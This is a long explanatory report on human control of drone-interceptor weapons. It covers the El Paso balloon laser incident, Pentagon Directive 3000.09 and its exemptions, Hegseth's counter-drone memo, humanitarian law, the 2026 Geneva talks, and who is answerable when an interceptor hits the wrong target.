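On Monday 9 February, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) personnel at Fort Bliss, an Army base next to El Paso's airport, fired a laser at what they thought were drug cartel drones. The targets were metallic party balloons, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*. The Pentagon had lent CBP the 20-kilowatt weapon, and nobody had coordinated its use with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Late on Tuesday, the FAA closed the airspace below 18,000 feet. It planned to keep it closed for ten days but reopened it within hours, after the White House became involved.

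The accounts disagree on some details. The New Republic's *El Paso Airport Closed After Military Shot Down Random Party Balloon* describes one balloon and attributes the shot to the military, while VICE's *Party Balloons and Lasers* describes four and attributes it to CBP. NewsOne's *FAA Shut Down El Paso Airspace To Fire A Laser*, citing NBC News, reports that it was still unclear who had ordered the shot.

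Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced that the authorities had dealt with a "cartel drone incursion" and that "the threat has been neutralized". The administration kept to that account after NBC's sources said the objects were balloons. Without those sources, the balloons might have been recorded as drones. Any count that relies on reports from whoever fired could contain the same error, which makes Ukraine's requirement for video valuable.

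At El Paso, people made the decision to fire, and that did not prevent the mistake, but a more careful check might have. A balloon drifts with the wind, so comparing the target's track with the wind's speed and direction could have raised doubts. A camera with a long lens might have shown that the target had no rotors. None of the accounts describes an imminent attack that would have ruled out such checks.

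### Decoys, friendly drones and helicopters

Military Times describes Russia's Gerbera and Parodiya decoys as foam-and-plywood models designed to use up interceptors and overload sensors. These decoys are real drones, so software that labels them as drones is correct. At February's rate, a crew would need about four sorties to destroy each decoy, and each one destroyed would count as a success in the official figures.

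An operator who recognised a decoy could save interceptors for a Shahed. But letting a drone pass is risky when the image is poor, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists the Gerbera as an attack drone, not a decoy. The decision is easier if another layer of defence can still stop a drone that the operator wrongly let through.

Ukraine's published totals have no entry for Ukrainian drones that interceptors hit by mistake, so they don't show how common these mistakes are. Operator approval can prevent them only if the operator has the up-to-date list of friendly flights described earlier.

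Interceptors also share airspace with crewed aircraft. Ukrainian helicopters destroyed more than 500 drones in April, hunting some of the same targets as the interceptor crews. An interceptor that lost its target near a helicopter might lock on to the helicopter instead. An operator who knew where the helicopters were could delay the launch, but after launch might have only a second or two to notice the error on the video.

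VICE reports that CBP fired the laser in El Paso before the FAA had finished its safety review, so nobody had established that it was safe for aircraft using the airport. The shot hit no aircraft and no wreckage fell on anyone, but the closure that followed this mistaken attack disrupted emergency care by forcing medical helicopters to divert to New Mexico.

### Wreckage

A successful interception can still hurt people on the ground. During the attack of 28 to 29 November, debris from downed drones fell at 13 places in Ukraine and drones struck another 27, according to UA.News. UNN reports that drone fragments fell in two districts of Kyiv in an attack that killed a woman and injured four other people. UNN doesn't specify what brought the drone down, so the case shows the general danger of wreckage but can't be blamed on an interceptor.

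If the interceptor has enough range, its operator can wait to attack until the target is over open ground, but commanders can do more to reduce the danger from falling wreckage through where they station crews. The 7th Air Assault Corps reports that Ukrainian forces now destroy Shaheds as the drones cross the front line, long before most of them would reach a city.

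## What do the rules require of human control?

No published rule requires the US military to have a person approve each interception. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them, and it exempts many automatic defences of crewed bases from senior review as long as an operator supervises them. The law of armed conflict limits what a force may attack and sets how carefully it must check, but does not specify how people and machines divide the work. In November 2026 governments agreed to spend two more years on rules for autonomous weapons, without deciding whether those rules will be binding. Inside the United States in peacetime, the law mainly covers which sites the military may protect and how it keeps other aircraft safe.

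### The wording of Directive 3000.09

The latest public text of Directive 3000.09 is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It mainly requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Limits set before an attack could satisfy the rule without a decision about each target, because a commander who decides where, when and against what an interceptor may act is also exercising judgment. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the situation. That flexibility makes sense for interceptors, since approving every target is much more useful at a quiet base than in a mass attack. But the directive sets no minimum, so two officers could both read it correctly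 and still disagree about whether the same 4.5-second approval was enough.

The directive's limits on time and area are easier to test. An autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended, or else stop or get further instructions from the operator. This is the closest the directive comes to a rule for an interceptor that loses its radio link. The interceptor may continue alone within those limits, but it must break off when it reaches them because it can't receive instructions. A drone that kept chasing a bird out of its permitted area would break the rule even if the operator had chosen the original target correctly.

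The controls must also make clear to a trained operator which actions the person performs and which the system does. An interceptor with an "engage" button would fit this requirement poorly if its crew didn't know whether pressing it started the attack or only confirmed one already under way. The military must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and test any later changes too.

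Pentagon officials have described the directive as stricter than its wording. In June 2026 an official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text does not require this, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without further human action. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, was more accurate when he told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

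The directive's exemption for "unarmed platforms" probably does not cover ramming drones. They have no warhead, but they are bought to destroy other drones by collision, and the directive covers kinetic force of any kind, lethal or not. The exemption for munitions that an operator guides by hand more plausibly covers a drone such as the Bumblebee V1, which soldiers fly into its target themselves. It would not cover the V2, which steers itself at the end of its flight.

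### Three interceptors under the directive

If an operator picks one of five marked drones on a screen and the interceptor then steers itself into it, the interceptor is a semi-autonomous weapon. Software may find the candidates, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the attack, as long as the operator decides which to engage. The weapon needs no senior review if it has no mode meant to choose targets itself. Promising to leave such a mode switched off is not enough. The smaller MARSS interceptor reportedly has an automatic last-ditch mode, so it would need the review unless another exemption covered that mode.

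Under the directive, an interceptor whose camera locks on only after launch can still qualify as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the sensor's search area are the selected ones. In the earlier example, a radar error of 35 metres in any direction gave the camera a square 70 metres wide to search. If the selected drone is alone in that square, the crew can reasonably rely on the lock. If a friendly drone is 40 metres away, the crew should wait, or use an interceptor that shows its lock before it attacks. The directive doesn't specify how high the probability must be.

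The operator may also select a group, but it must be a specific one. Twelve drones approaching in formation would probably qualify, much like the directive's example of a particular flight of enemy aircraft. An interceptor told to attack any Shahed that enters a zone is autonomous, because "any Shahed" is a type of target rather than a specific group. Just Security describes a harder case, in which an operator selects a tank formation and it scatters before the weapons arrive. The directive doesn't settle whether a weapon may then search for the individual tanks. Drones could scatter in the same way within seconds.

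An operator who approves a proposed target has selected it, but an operator who doesn't respond to a request probably hasn't, because they may have been looking at another screen. Airbus' Bird of Prey can attack when its operator does not respond, and that setting would normally make the weapon autonomous.

Now suppose an interceptor guards a crewed base and chooses its own targets while an operator watches. The weapon is autonomous, but it is exempt from senior review if it meets all of these conditions:

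- An operator supervises it and can stop an attack before it causes unacceptable damage.
- It attacks materiel, meaning equipment and not people.
- It defends a fixed installation that has people in it, although the launcher itself can be somewhere else.
- It is there to stop attacks that are time-critical or that come in such numbers that they could saturate the defence.

Four jet-powered drones heading for a barracks easily meet the last condition. A quadcopter hovering by the fence with a camera may not, because it isn't attacking and the crew has time to respond. The exemption depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, and commanders need specific approval to use it outside the exempt purposes. A base could therefore have an automatic mode for raids and still need an operator to select a lone camera drone as a target.

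Supervision is the condition most likely to be met formally but not in practice. The directive defines it by what the designers allow the operator to do, which for a fast interceptor may be very little. Against a 140 m/s drone, as calculated earlier, the operator has about a third of a second to abort after seeing the target on video. If the link fails, nobody is supervising the interceptor.

The exemption covers only the senior review. The weapon still needs testing, trained operators and a legal review, and it must allow appropriate human judgment. The Pentagon is also supposed to document why the exemption applies, before formal development and again before fielding.

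If an interceptor has no supervisor and guards an unstaffed power station, the exemption for static defence does not apply. The exemption for force that is both non-lethal and non-kinetic does not apply either, because ramming is kinetic. The interceptor therefore needs the senior review, but the directive does not ban it.

Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering review the system with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second review takes place before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. Among other things, the reviewers check that the design accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. The deputy secretary can waive review in an urgent case. Tests and exercises don't count as fielding, so a trial like the one at Fort Benning would not trigger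 the second review, but putting a prototype into operational use would.

| Interceptor | Class | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator picks each drone | semi-autonomous | no, if it has no autonomous mode |
| It picks its own targets at a crewed base, under supervision | operator-supervised autonomous | no, against equipment in a time-critical or saturation attack |
| It picks its own targets at an unstaffed power station, unwatched | autonomous | yes, before formal development and before fielding |
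| It guards the same station, but a remote operator picks each drone | semi-autonomous | no, if it has no autonomous mode |

The last row shows a weakness. The need for senior review depends on who selects the target, not on how well that person can judge it. A programme can therefore avoid the review by adding a remote operator who selects every target, even if that operator has only a few seconds and a symbol on a map to go on. An unwatched interceptor that acts only at night, in closed airspace and below a set height would need the review, although those limits might prevent more mistakes than the hurried operator would. The directive does require controls that support informed decisions, so a bad approval screen could still fail testing.

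### The update due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a replacement by the end of November. In mid-August the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still gave the version of 25 January 2023. That was three weeks before the deadline, so the list doesn't show whether the Pentagon missed it. The 2023 text remains the best guide to the policy, but the Pentagon could have revised it without publishing the new version.

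The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the update, calls for faster adoption of military AI and an annual review of the directive. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it requires the update to respect the chain of command. It never uses the phrase "human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", a standard that a supervised interceptor could meet without anyone approving its targets. The Pentagon could comply with the memorandum and keep the 2023 wording, or it could move towards supervision.

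The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable a military AI system or prevent its use. This could affect safeguards that makers build in, such as Perennial's reported refusal to support fully autonomous engagement. The requirement doesn't clearly forbid Perennial's approach, because leaving out an autonomous mode is different from being able to switch a product off remotely. But it would be a problem for a company that kept a remote veto over how soldiers used its interceptors.

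Senator Ruben Gallego worries that speed will weaken the safeguards. In his letter to the defence secretary, he asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He wanted Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Like the directive, the draft does not define that phrase.

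CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should treat command software, which merges sensor data and selects targets, as a weapon system in its own right. This change would matter more for interceptors. If the rules cover only the drone, reviewers could miss a change in the software's settings that takes the decision away from the operator. The 2023 directive already partly covers such changes, because it requires a new review if an autonomous weapon's algorithms differ substantially from the approved version. Classifying the command software separately would make these changes harder to overlook.

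Even if the directive's text changes, the Pentagon will need people to carry it out. The 2023 version requires AI in weapons to be consistent with a department-wide plan for responsible AI. In April 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found 29 of that plan's 64 efforts incomplete. The office responsible had filled three of its ten authorised positions as of February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to share experience across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Reviewers therefore have to check weapons against a plan that is nearly half unfinished, though this does not show that anyone tested an interceptor badly, since the armed services do much of the testing themselves.

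### Recording delay as a risk

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's counter-drone memo addresses a different problem, the time it takes to get permission. He signed it on 28 September 2026 and issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to JIATF 401.

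An official who refuses a request must give a signed explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If nobody acts within 30 days, the person who made the request must notify the secretary's office. Officials can also grant interim or conditional approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, which lets operators use the equipment while the longer paperwork continues.

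There is good reason to count delay as a risk, because a base without a defence is also in danger, and a reviewer who considers only what might go wrong with the interceptor will tend to refuse too often. But the memo makes refusing more work than approving, because a reviewer who doubts a detector's results now has to defend that doubt in writing to the task force whose job is to get such equipment into use. The Pentagon could balance this by also requiring a short signed reason for each approval, with the error rates the reviewer relied on.

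The memo sets a target of about ten days for legal review, counted from when the reviewers have the necessary information. That deadline is much less worrying if another service has already reviewed the same weapon than if the lawyers are seeing it for the first time. The directive requires the review to cover all applicable domestic and international law, and an automatic mode raises questions that a hand-flown drone does not. Whether ten days is enough will depend largely on what counts as "necessary information". It may be enough if reviewers can insist on seeing the abort rules and the detector's false-alarm rate before the ten days begin.

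The September version gave a deputy general counsel for weapons programmes a role in these reviews. The November correction instead has the services send completed reviews to the Pentagon's Office of the General Counsel through the legal adviser of JIATF 401. Vincent reports that Hegseth also removed a line about that deputy general counsel helping to coordinate a fielding review. It isn't clear whether this was the senior review under Directive 3000.09, but even if it was, deleting a line from a memo would not cancel a requirement in the directive.

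Under the memo, officials must also reuse one another's work, and services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Reuse makes sense for questions such as whether a battery can catch fire, because the answer doesn't depend on the base. It is riskier for target recognition, because the *SimD3* detector did much worse on images from an unfamiliar dataset. An approval based on one base's tests may therefore be of little use to the next base. Deployment at a coastal base with many gulls should count as a new use even if the interceptor has the same software.

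The department's announcement, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, states that the memo does not change the rules on when forces may use counter-drone equipment. In principle, the memo gets interceptors to bases sooner but gives their crews no new right to attack.

### What the law of armed conflict adds

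International humanitarian law applies in an armed conflict regardless of what the Pentagon's directive requires. The main rules on attacks are in the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law. The protocol defines an attack as violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so shooting down an incoming drone counts as an attack.

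The rule of distinction requires attacks to be directed only at combatants and military objectives. An enemy Shahed is clearly a military objective. A small camera drone over the front line is a military objective if a soldier is using it to find targets, but not if a journalist is using it to film a damaged village. Whether a drone is a military objective therefore depends on what it is for, which sensors can't measure.

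Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. For an interceptor, that harm comes mostly from wreckage, from a warhead that lands somewhere else, or from hitting the wrong aircraft. Ramming a Shahed over a street is easy to justify if the drone is about to hit a crowded barracks. Ramming a camera drone that is already flying home is harder to justify, particularly if the crew could wait until it reached open fields. The interceptor's software can estimate where wreckage might fall, but a person has to weigh the danger against the military advantage, either at the time or when setting the limits.

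The rule on precautions bears most directly on human control. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose methods that reduce harm to civilians, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. What is feasible depends on the time available, so the law requires less checking against a fast drone than a slow one. A short warning does not excuse poor preparation, though. A commander who expects fast drones can close the airspace and keep the flight list on the operator's screen.

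Under the duty to cancel, a crew that can abort an attack must do so when it learns of a mistake in time. The duty does not require every weapon to have an abort function. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, and armies have used shells lawfully for as long as these rules have existed. But leaving out an abort function removes a precaution, which makes the checks before launch more important.

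None of these rules requires a person to approve each target. But they are addressed to people who plan and decide, and the Pentagon's law-of-war manual takes the view that they impose duties on people rather than weapons. A commander can rely on an automatic interceptor only after making the judgments the rules require well enough for where and when it will operate. This is a legal as well as a practical reason for tight limits on an automatic mode.

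### The Geneva talks

Many governments want rules written specifically for autonomous weapons. They have discussed such rules for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 member countries hold a review conference every five years. At the November 2026 conference in Geneva, they agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter article drawing on several news reports.

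The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, had proposed a two-year mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol, but some countries rejected the word "negotiate", so the instrument could now be a treaty or a declaration with no legal force. The members must also agree on it by consensus, so a single country can block it.

Nearly 100 countries had pushed for binding rules soon. The United States opposed that and proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. The outcome kept the short deadline but did not commit countries to a treaty. Russia also opposed binding rules, and its procedural objections led organisers to call off some formal sessions. Diplomats accused the Russian delegation of filibustering but described the American one as seeking consensus.

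The division isn't simply between countries that make advanced weapons and those that don't. Banner and Backbone compares accounts that disagree about France and Germany. The Guardian listed both among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, while NPR counted them among at least 50 that called for a strict timetable towards binding rules. France and Germany may have accepted a weaker result than they first asked for, or the two outlets may have classified the same position differently.

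For ramming interceptors, the most important question is whether the instrument will cover weapons that attack only objects. A group of government experts has been drafting possible elements of it, and its 2025 draft described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. That wording does not require the target to be a person, so it could include an interceptor that finds and rams drones by itself. But a government that wanted to exclude such interceptors could argue that they aren't "lethal" because they are built to destroy unmanned machines and aren't meant to kill anyone. The draft isn't binding, so the scope remains open until the member countries adopt a text.

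An interceptor designed to hit only equipment can still mistake a light aircraft for a drone, which weakens the argument that rules on "lethal" weapons don't cover it. An exemption based on the intended target would depend on the maker's description of the weapon rather than on evidence that it can tell the two apart. A better exemption would also require closed airspace, or some other good reason to think that nobody is on board the target.

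The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes humanitarian law, already treats the two kinds of target differently. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. It also wants them used only where there are no civilians, and only if a person can supervise them and intervene in time.

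An interceptor that attacks only Shahed-type drones, at night, in a closed zone and with an operator able to stop it, could fit the Red Cross proposal. The unwatched interceptor at the power station would not, because nobody could intervene. The exempt interceptor at a crewed base might also fail if hobby drones and light aircraft fly nearby. The proposal is therefore stricter than Directive 3000.09 about the surroundings, but it does not require a person to select each drone.

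Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told Al Jazeera that the "fundamental ethical concern" is having an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions. That concern has little force when the target is an unmanned drone over empty ground, but it applies fully if the software mistakenly selects a crewed aircraft.

Even a binding agreement would leave much of the American debate unresolved. The convention applies to armed conflicts, so it would not normally govern a base in Texas that uses an interceptor to ram a hobbyist's quadcopter in peacetime.

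### Attacking drones at home

Inside the United States, the main legal authority for the military to counter drones is Section 130i of Title 10 of the US Code. Without it, shooting at a drone could break federal law, which treats drones as aircraft and makes destroying an aircraft a crime. Section 130i lets the defence secretary authorise troops and civilian staff to track a drone, jam it, seize it or use "reasonable force" to destroy it. The drone must threaten a covered facility or asset, meaning one tied to a mission listed in the section, such as nuclear deterrence or missile defence.

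The section contains no rule on autonomy. It authorizes people, and an interceptor that somebody has switched on presumably acts under that person's authority. But the section requires a threat, and a system that attacks everything in a zone cannot establish that each drone is a threat unless the conditions for entering the zone already establish it. A hobbyist's drone that drifts over the fence by accident would be in the zone but might not be a threat. At a quiet base, this is a strong practical argument for having a person decide, even though the statute doesn't explicitly require it.

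Guidance that JIATF 401 announced in January 2026 gives base commanders more room to act. They no longer have to treat the fence as the limit of the area they defend, and they can treat unauthorised surveillance of a covered site as a threat on that basis alone. Acting further out gives an interceptor crew more time to decide, but this helps only if the crew uses the time to find out whose drone it is. A wider area also contains more harmless drones, and wreckage is more likely to fall on land that the military doesn't control.

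Whether an unwatched interceptor could defend the power station depends on who uses it and where. The senior review under Directive 3000.09 could approve the interceptor for that purpose, and the military might use it abroad. In the United States, a civilian power station is not normally a covered military facility under Section 130i, so approval of the weapon would not give anyone permission to use it there. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice have separate powers for some other sites. Buying a ramming drone would not give a power company the right to attack aircraft with it, and the Pentagon's directive would not apply to the company.

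The Pentagon has to coordinate with the Transportation Department and the FAA when its use of Section 130i might affect aviation safety. In one respect this is harder for a rammer than for a jammer, because a rammer is another fast aircraft in the same airspace. The FAA would need to know how high it can climb, where it goes after an abort and where the wreckage could land. No crew could settle this in the seconds before an attack, so the services and the FAA have to agree on areas and heights in advance. The laser shot near El Paso's airport showed how much disruption can follow when they haven't agreed. In November 2026, DefenseScoop reported that federal agencies had agreed on a memorandum of understanding about countering unauthorised drones without compromising civilian safety.

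Germany's constitution, by contrast, makes protection against drones at home mainly a matter for the police and limits the armed forces to a supporting role in serious emergencies. Soldiers can defend their own barracks, but the police are normally responsible for protecting a civilian power station. In 2013 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the federal government as a whole must decide whether to deploy the military in a disaster that affects more than one state, and that the defence minister cannot decide alone even when time is short. That requirement is poorly suited to stopping a drone 18 seconds from its target. In late 2025 the federal cabinet approved a bill to let the armed forces use weapons against drones when the police need help.

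An earlier German ruling distinguishes between aircraft with and without people on board more explicitly than American policy does. In 2006 the same court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects in order to save others. The court did not extend that objection to an aircraft with nobody on board. Under this reasoning, German law can accept destroying a drone far more easily than destroying a light aircraft, and an interceptor crew's most important check would be whether anyone is inside the target.

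## Who is answerable when an interceptor hits the wrong thing?

International law treats a mistaken interceptor attack as an act of the state whose forces used the interceptor, whether a person or software chose the target. Holding an individual criminally responsible is harder because courts usually require intent or recklessness, and most mistaken attacks involve neither. As software makes more of the decisions, fault shifts from the operator towards the commander who set the limits and the officials who approved the system. If all of them acted reasonably, nobody may be at fault, and victims would then be compensated only if the state chose to pay.

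### Four kinds of answerability

| Kind | What the accuser must show | Who can bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | intent or knowledge, sometimes recklessness or negligence | an operator, commander, official or programmer |
| Disciplinary | that someone broke an order or neglected a duty | anyone under military or civil-service discipline |
| Civil | carelessness or a defective product, and the harm it caused | the government or the maker |
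| State | that the act was the state's and broke an international obligation | the state |

A soldier who honestly mistakes a light aircraft for a Shahed doesn't intend to kill its pilot. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, though other tribunals have accepted recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), a commander or programmer who helped cause an unlawful attack is criminally liable only if a prosecutor can prove one of these states of mind. Proving this is hardest when the attack resulted from a malfunction or a misread sensor. National military law can go further. An American court martial can convict someone of negligent homicide or dereliction of duty without proof of intent.

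Discipline is quicker and needs less proof. A commander can reprimand an operator or revoke their certification for skipping a check, even if the check would have made no difference. But a commander can't discipline the manufacturer, and discipline doesn't compensate the victim.

The maker can face civil claims. The law blog Rethinking SLIC points out that neither negligence nor strict liability, which requires no carelessness, depends on a criminal state of mind. In the United States, people can sue the federal government only where Congress allows it. The main statute covers negligence by federal employees, but excludes claims that arise from combat in wartime or that arise abroad. A 1988 Supreme Court decision also generally protects a military contractor from liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor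 warned of the dangers it knew about. A company that hid its detector's false-alarm rate could lose that protection.

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Zigane (2026) explains in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* that the conduct of a state's armed forces counts as the state's own, even when they use AI. To be responsible, the state must also have broken an obligation, such as the duty to distinguish civilian from military targets. A state that supplied the interceptor can share responsibility only if it knew the circumstances that made the attack unlawful and intended its help to make the attack easier. Selling Merops to an ally would not normally meet that test.

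### Three invented cases

The following cases are invented. They use the four patterns of control described earlier.

Suppose a base's own survey quadcopter flies home ten minutes early and an interceptor destroys it. Nobody is hurt, so this is a matter for discipline. If a pilot flew the interceptor by hand and the quadcopter was on the flight list, the pilot should have checked the list. If the operator picked a hostile drone and the camera locked on to the quadcopter beside it, the operator chose correctly, and investigators should ask who allowed a launch with a friendly drone so close. If the operator approved a target that the software had proposed, the operator's responsibility depends largely on whether the screen showed the early return. If the software was attacking whatever entered an active zone, the operator didn't choose the target, and the commander should have grounded friendly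 drones or switched the zone off.

The stakes are much higher if the interceptor hits a light aircraft at night and kills the two people on board.

| Pattern of control | Who could best have prevented it | What would put them at fault |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot flies the whole attack | the pilot | ignoring cabin lights on the video |
| A person picks, software steers | the operator, or the maker if the lock jumped to another aircraft | not checking the flight list, or hiding a known fault in the lock |
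| Software proposes, a person approves | the operator if there was time to check, otherwise whoever set the procedure | approving despite contrary evidence, or giving operators four seconds and a map symbol |
| Software attacks anything in the zone | the commander and the officials who approved the mode | activating the zone beside an open airfield, or never testing the software on light aircraft |

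Officials who approve a system can see a danger that no operator can. Suppose the software mistook a light aircraft for an attack drone in 3 of 200 test trials, a risk of 1.5% per aircraft, and that 40 light aircraft stray into the zone around a base each year. An operator there might work for years without seeing the error, but the chance of at least one error in a year is 1 − 0.985⁴⁰, or about 45%. An official who approves the software for ten such bases should expect about six errors a year. If the official knew this and approved an automatic mode anyway, a prosecutor could argue recklessness.

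Now suppose the software made no mistakes in those 200 trials. A system with a true error rate of 1.5% would still have about a 5% chance of achieving that result. The official could have approved the software in good faith, the commander could have closed the airspace, and the dead pilot could have strayed in with a broken transponder. Two people would be dead with nobody clearly at fault. More testing would make this less likely, but no number of trials can prove that the error rate is zero.

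In the last case, the interceptor hits the right target, an armed quadcopter, but the wreckage falls through the roof of a house and injures someone inside. Because the identification was correct, responsibility depends more on who chose where the collision happened. A pilot might be at fault if they could have waited until the quadcopter was over open fields. In an active zone, the commander made that choice. In the earlier example, a wreck falling from 100 metres could travel up to 270 metres horizontally, so a commander who let the zone end 100 metres from the nearest houses did not leave enough room.

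If the commander left enough room but a strong wind carried the wreck further, the family might struggle to win compensation in court. In 1972 the Supreme Court rejected a claim by a couple whose house was damaged by sonic booms from military aircraft, because the law allowing such suits required a negligent or wrongful act. Another statute lets the armed forces pay for some damage from non-combat activities without proof of negligence, but it is uncertain whether ramming a hostile drone over an American town counts as a non-combat activity.

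### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers regard the possibility that nobody is responsible as a reason not to use autonomous weapons at all. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an intelligent aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It has made no error and has reasons of its own. His argument goes as follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
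2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned of the weapon's limits, or if it made choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because it is unfair to blame an officer for a choice that the machine made.
4. The machine can't be responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon in war.

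Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to be blamed.

Sparrow's argument is about deaths, so it doesn't apply when an interceptor destroys an empty drone. It could apply to the light aircraft, but Sparrow accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, and he objects only to weapons for which this is typical. In most versions of the light-aircraft case, somebody had a fair chance to prevent the deaths.

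The argument also depends on the machine making choices in a fuller sense than today's interceptors do, since their software only compares a detector's score with a threshold that an engineer set. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that it sometimes goes astray, it may be enough like long-range artillery for the officer who ordered its use to remain responsible. An interceptor that mistakes a Cessna for a Shahed fits that description. Its error may be hard to explain, as the Delft network's rudder movements were, but that doesn't mean the machine made a decision for reasons of its own.

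*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's responsibility gap and argues that autonomous weapons are not morally wrong in principle. For interceptors, it's enough that people chose the training pictures, the threshold, the zone and the number of tests, and that each of them can answer for their own choice. A narrower gap remains in the law, because a series of small, reasonable choices can end in two deaths without anyone having the state of mind that a criminal court requires.

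### Can commanders or states fill the gap?

One proposed answer is command responsibility, a doctrine that Justice in Conflict traces to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. It makes superiors liable if they knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch (2015) objects that a robot can't have the state of mind needed to commit a crime, so the commander has no crime to prevent or punish. That objection is sound, but a commander who activates an automatic zone knowing that passenger aircraft cross it could still be guilty of their own reckless act.

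In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. For an interceptor, the natural person to sign is the official who approves its automatic mode. An official who expects to answer personally for its errors has a strong reason to read the test results. But a signature can't create criminal intent, and it would be unfair to punish an official for an error that good tests had missed. The promise would work better as a condition of holding the office, with resignation or dismissal as the penalty.

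States are better placed than individuals to pay compensation. Zigane argues that every state has a legal interest in seeing the rules of war obeyed. Other states can respond to a breach by, for example, suspending exports of autonomous weapons or their parts. But Zigane finds that states are reluctant to do this because of their alliances and the money they earn from arms sales. If the crew took every feasible precaution, their state may not have broken any obligation.

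Crootof (2022) writes in *War Torts* that under international law, nobody is liable for acts of war that are lawful but unintentionally harm civilians. She proposes an international system under which states would pay for such harm. The injured person in the house would then not have to prove that the commander drew the zone badly or that the software had a fault. Having to pay for every accident would also give a state a reason to use interceptors less often near houses, whereas a negligence rule would only encourage it to use them carefully.

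Air defence makes this proposal harder to apply. If Russia sends a Shahed over Kyiv and a Ukrainian interceptor brings it down on a house, strict liability could make Ukraine pay for damage that Russia's attack caused. Ukraine could compensate the family and then claim the money from Russia, but it might wait a long time. Still, a family shouldn't have to wait for two governments to settle who owes what, so the defender should pay first if it can afford to.

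A government can compensate victims' families without settling who was at fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the people killed on Iran Air Flight 655, but did not admit liability. Compensation can't replace an investigation, though, because families who are paid still may not know whose decision went wrong.

### When the operator takes the blame

After a mistake, the operator is the easiest person to identify, because the log records their name and when they pressed the button. But they may have had only four seconds to decide, with just a map symbol and a label reading "hostile" to go on. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame, which protects the people who designed and approved the system.

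Sparrow predicted in 2007 that requiring human approval would avoid the responsibility gap for a while, but that the gap would return once people had to rely on a machine to interpret the situation. His example was a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong. An interceptor operator who approves a target shown as a symbol on a map is in much the same position.

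Accident investigators use the substitution test to judge whether another competent person would have done the same. An armed force could replay the incident for 20 trained operators, with the same screen and the same four seconds, mixing it with ordinary targets so that they don't know which one matters. If 18 of them also approve the attack, punishing the original operator will not prevent the next mistake, and investigators should examine the screen and the procedure. If only two approve it, the original operator probably missed something that others would have noticed.

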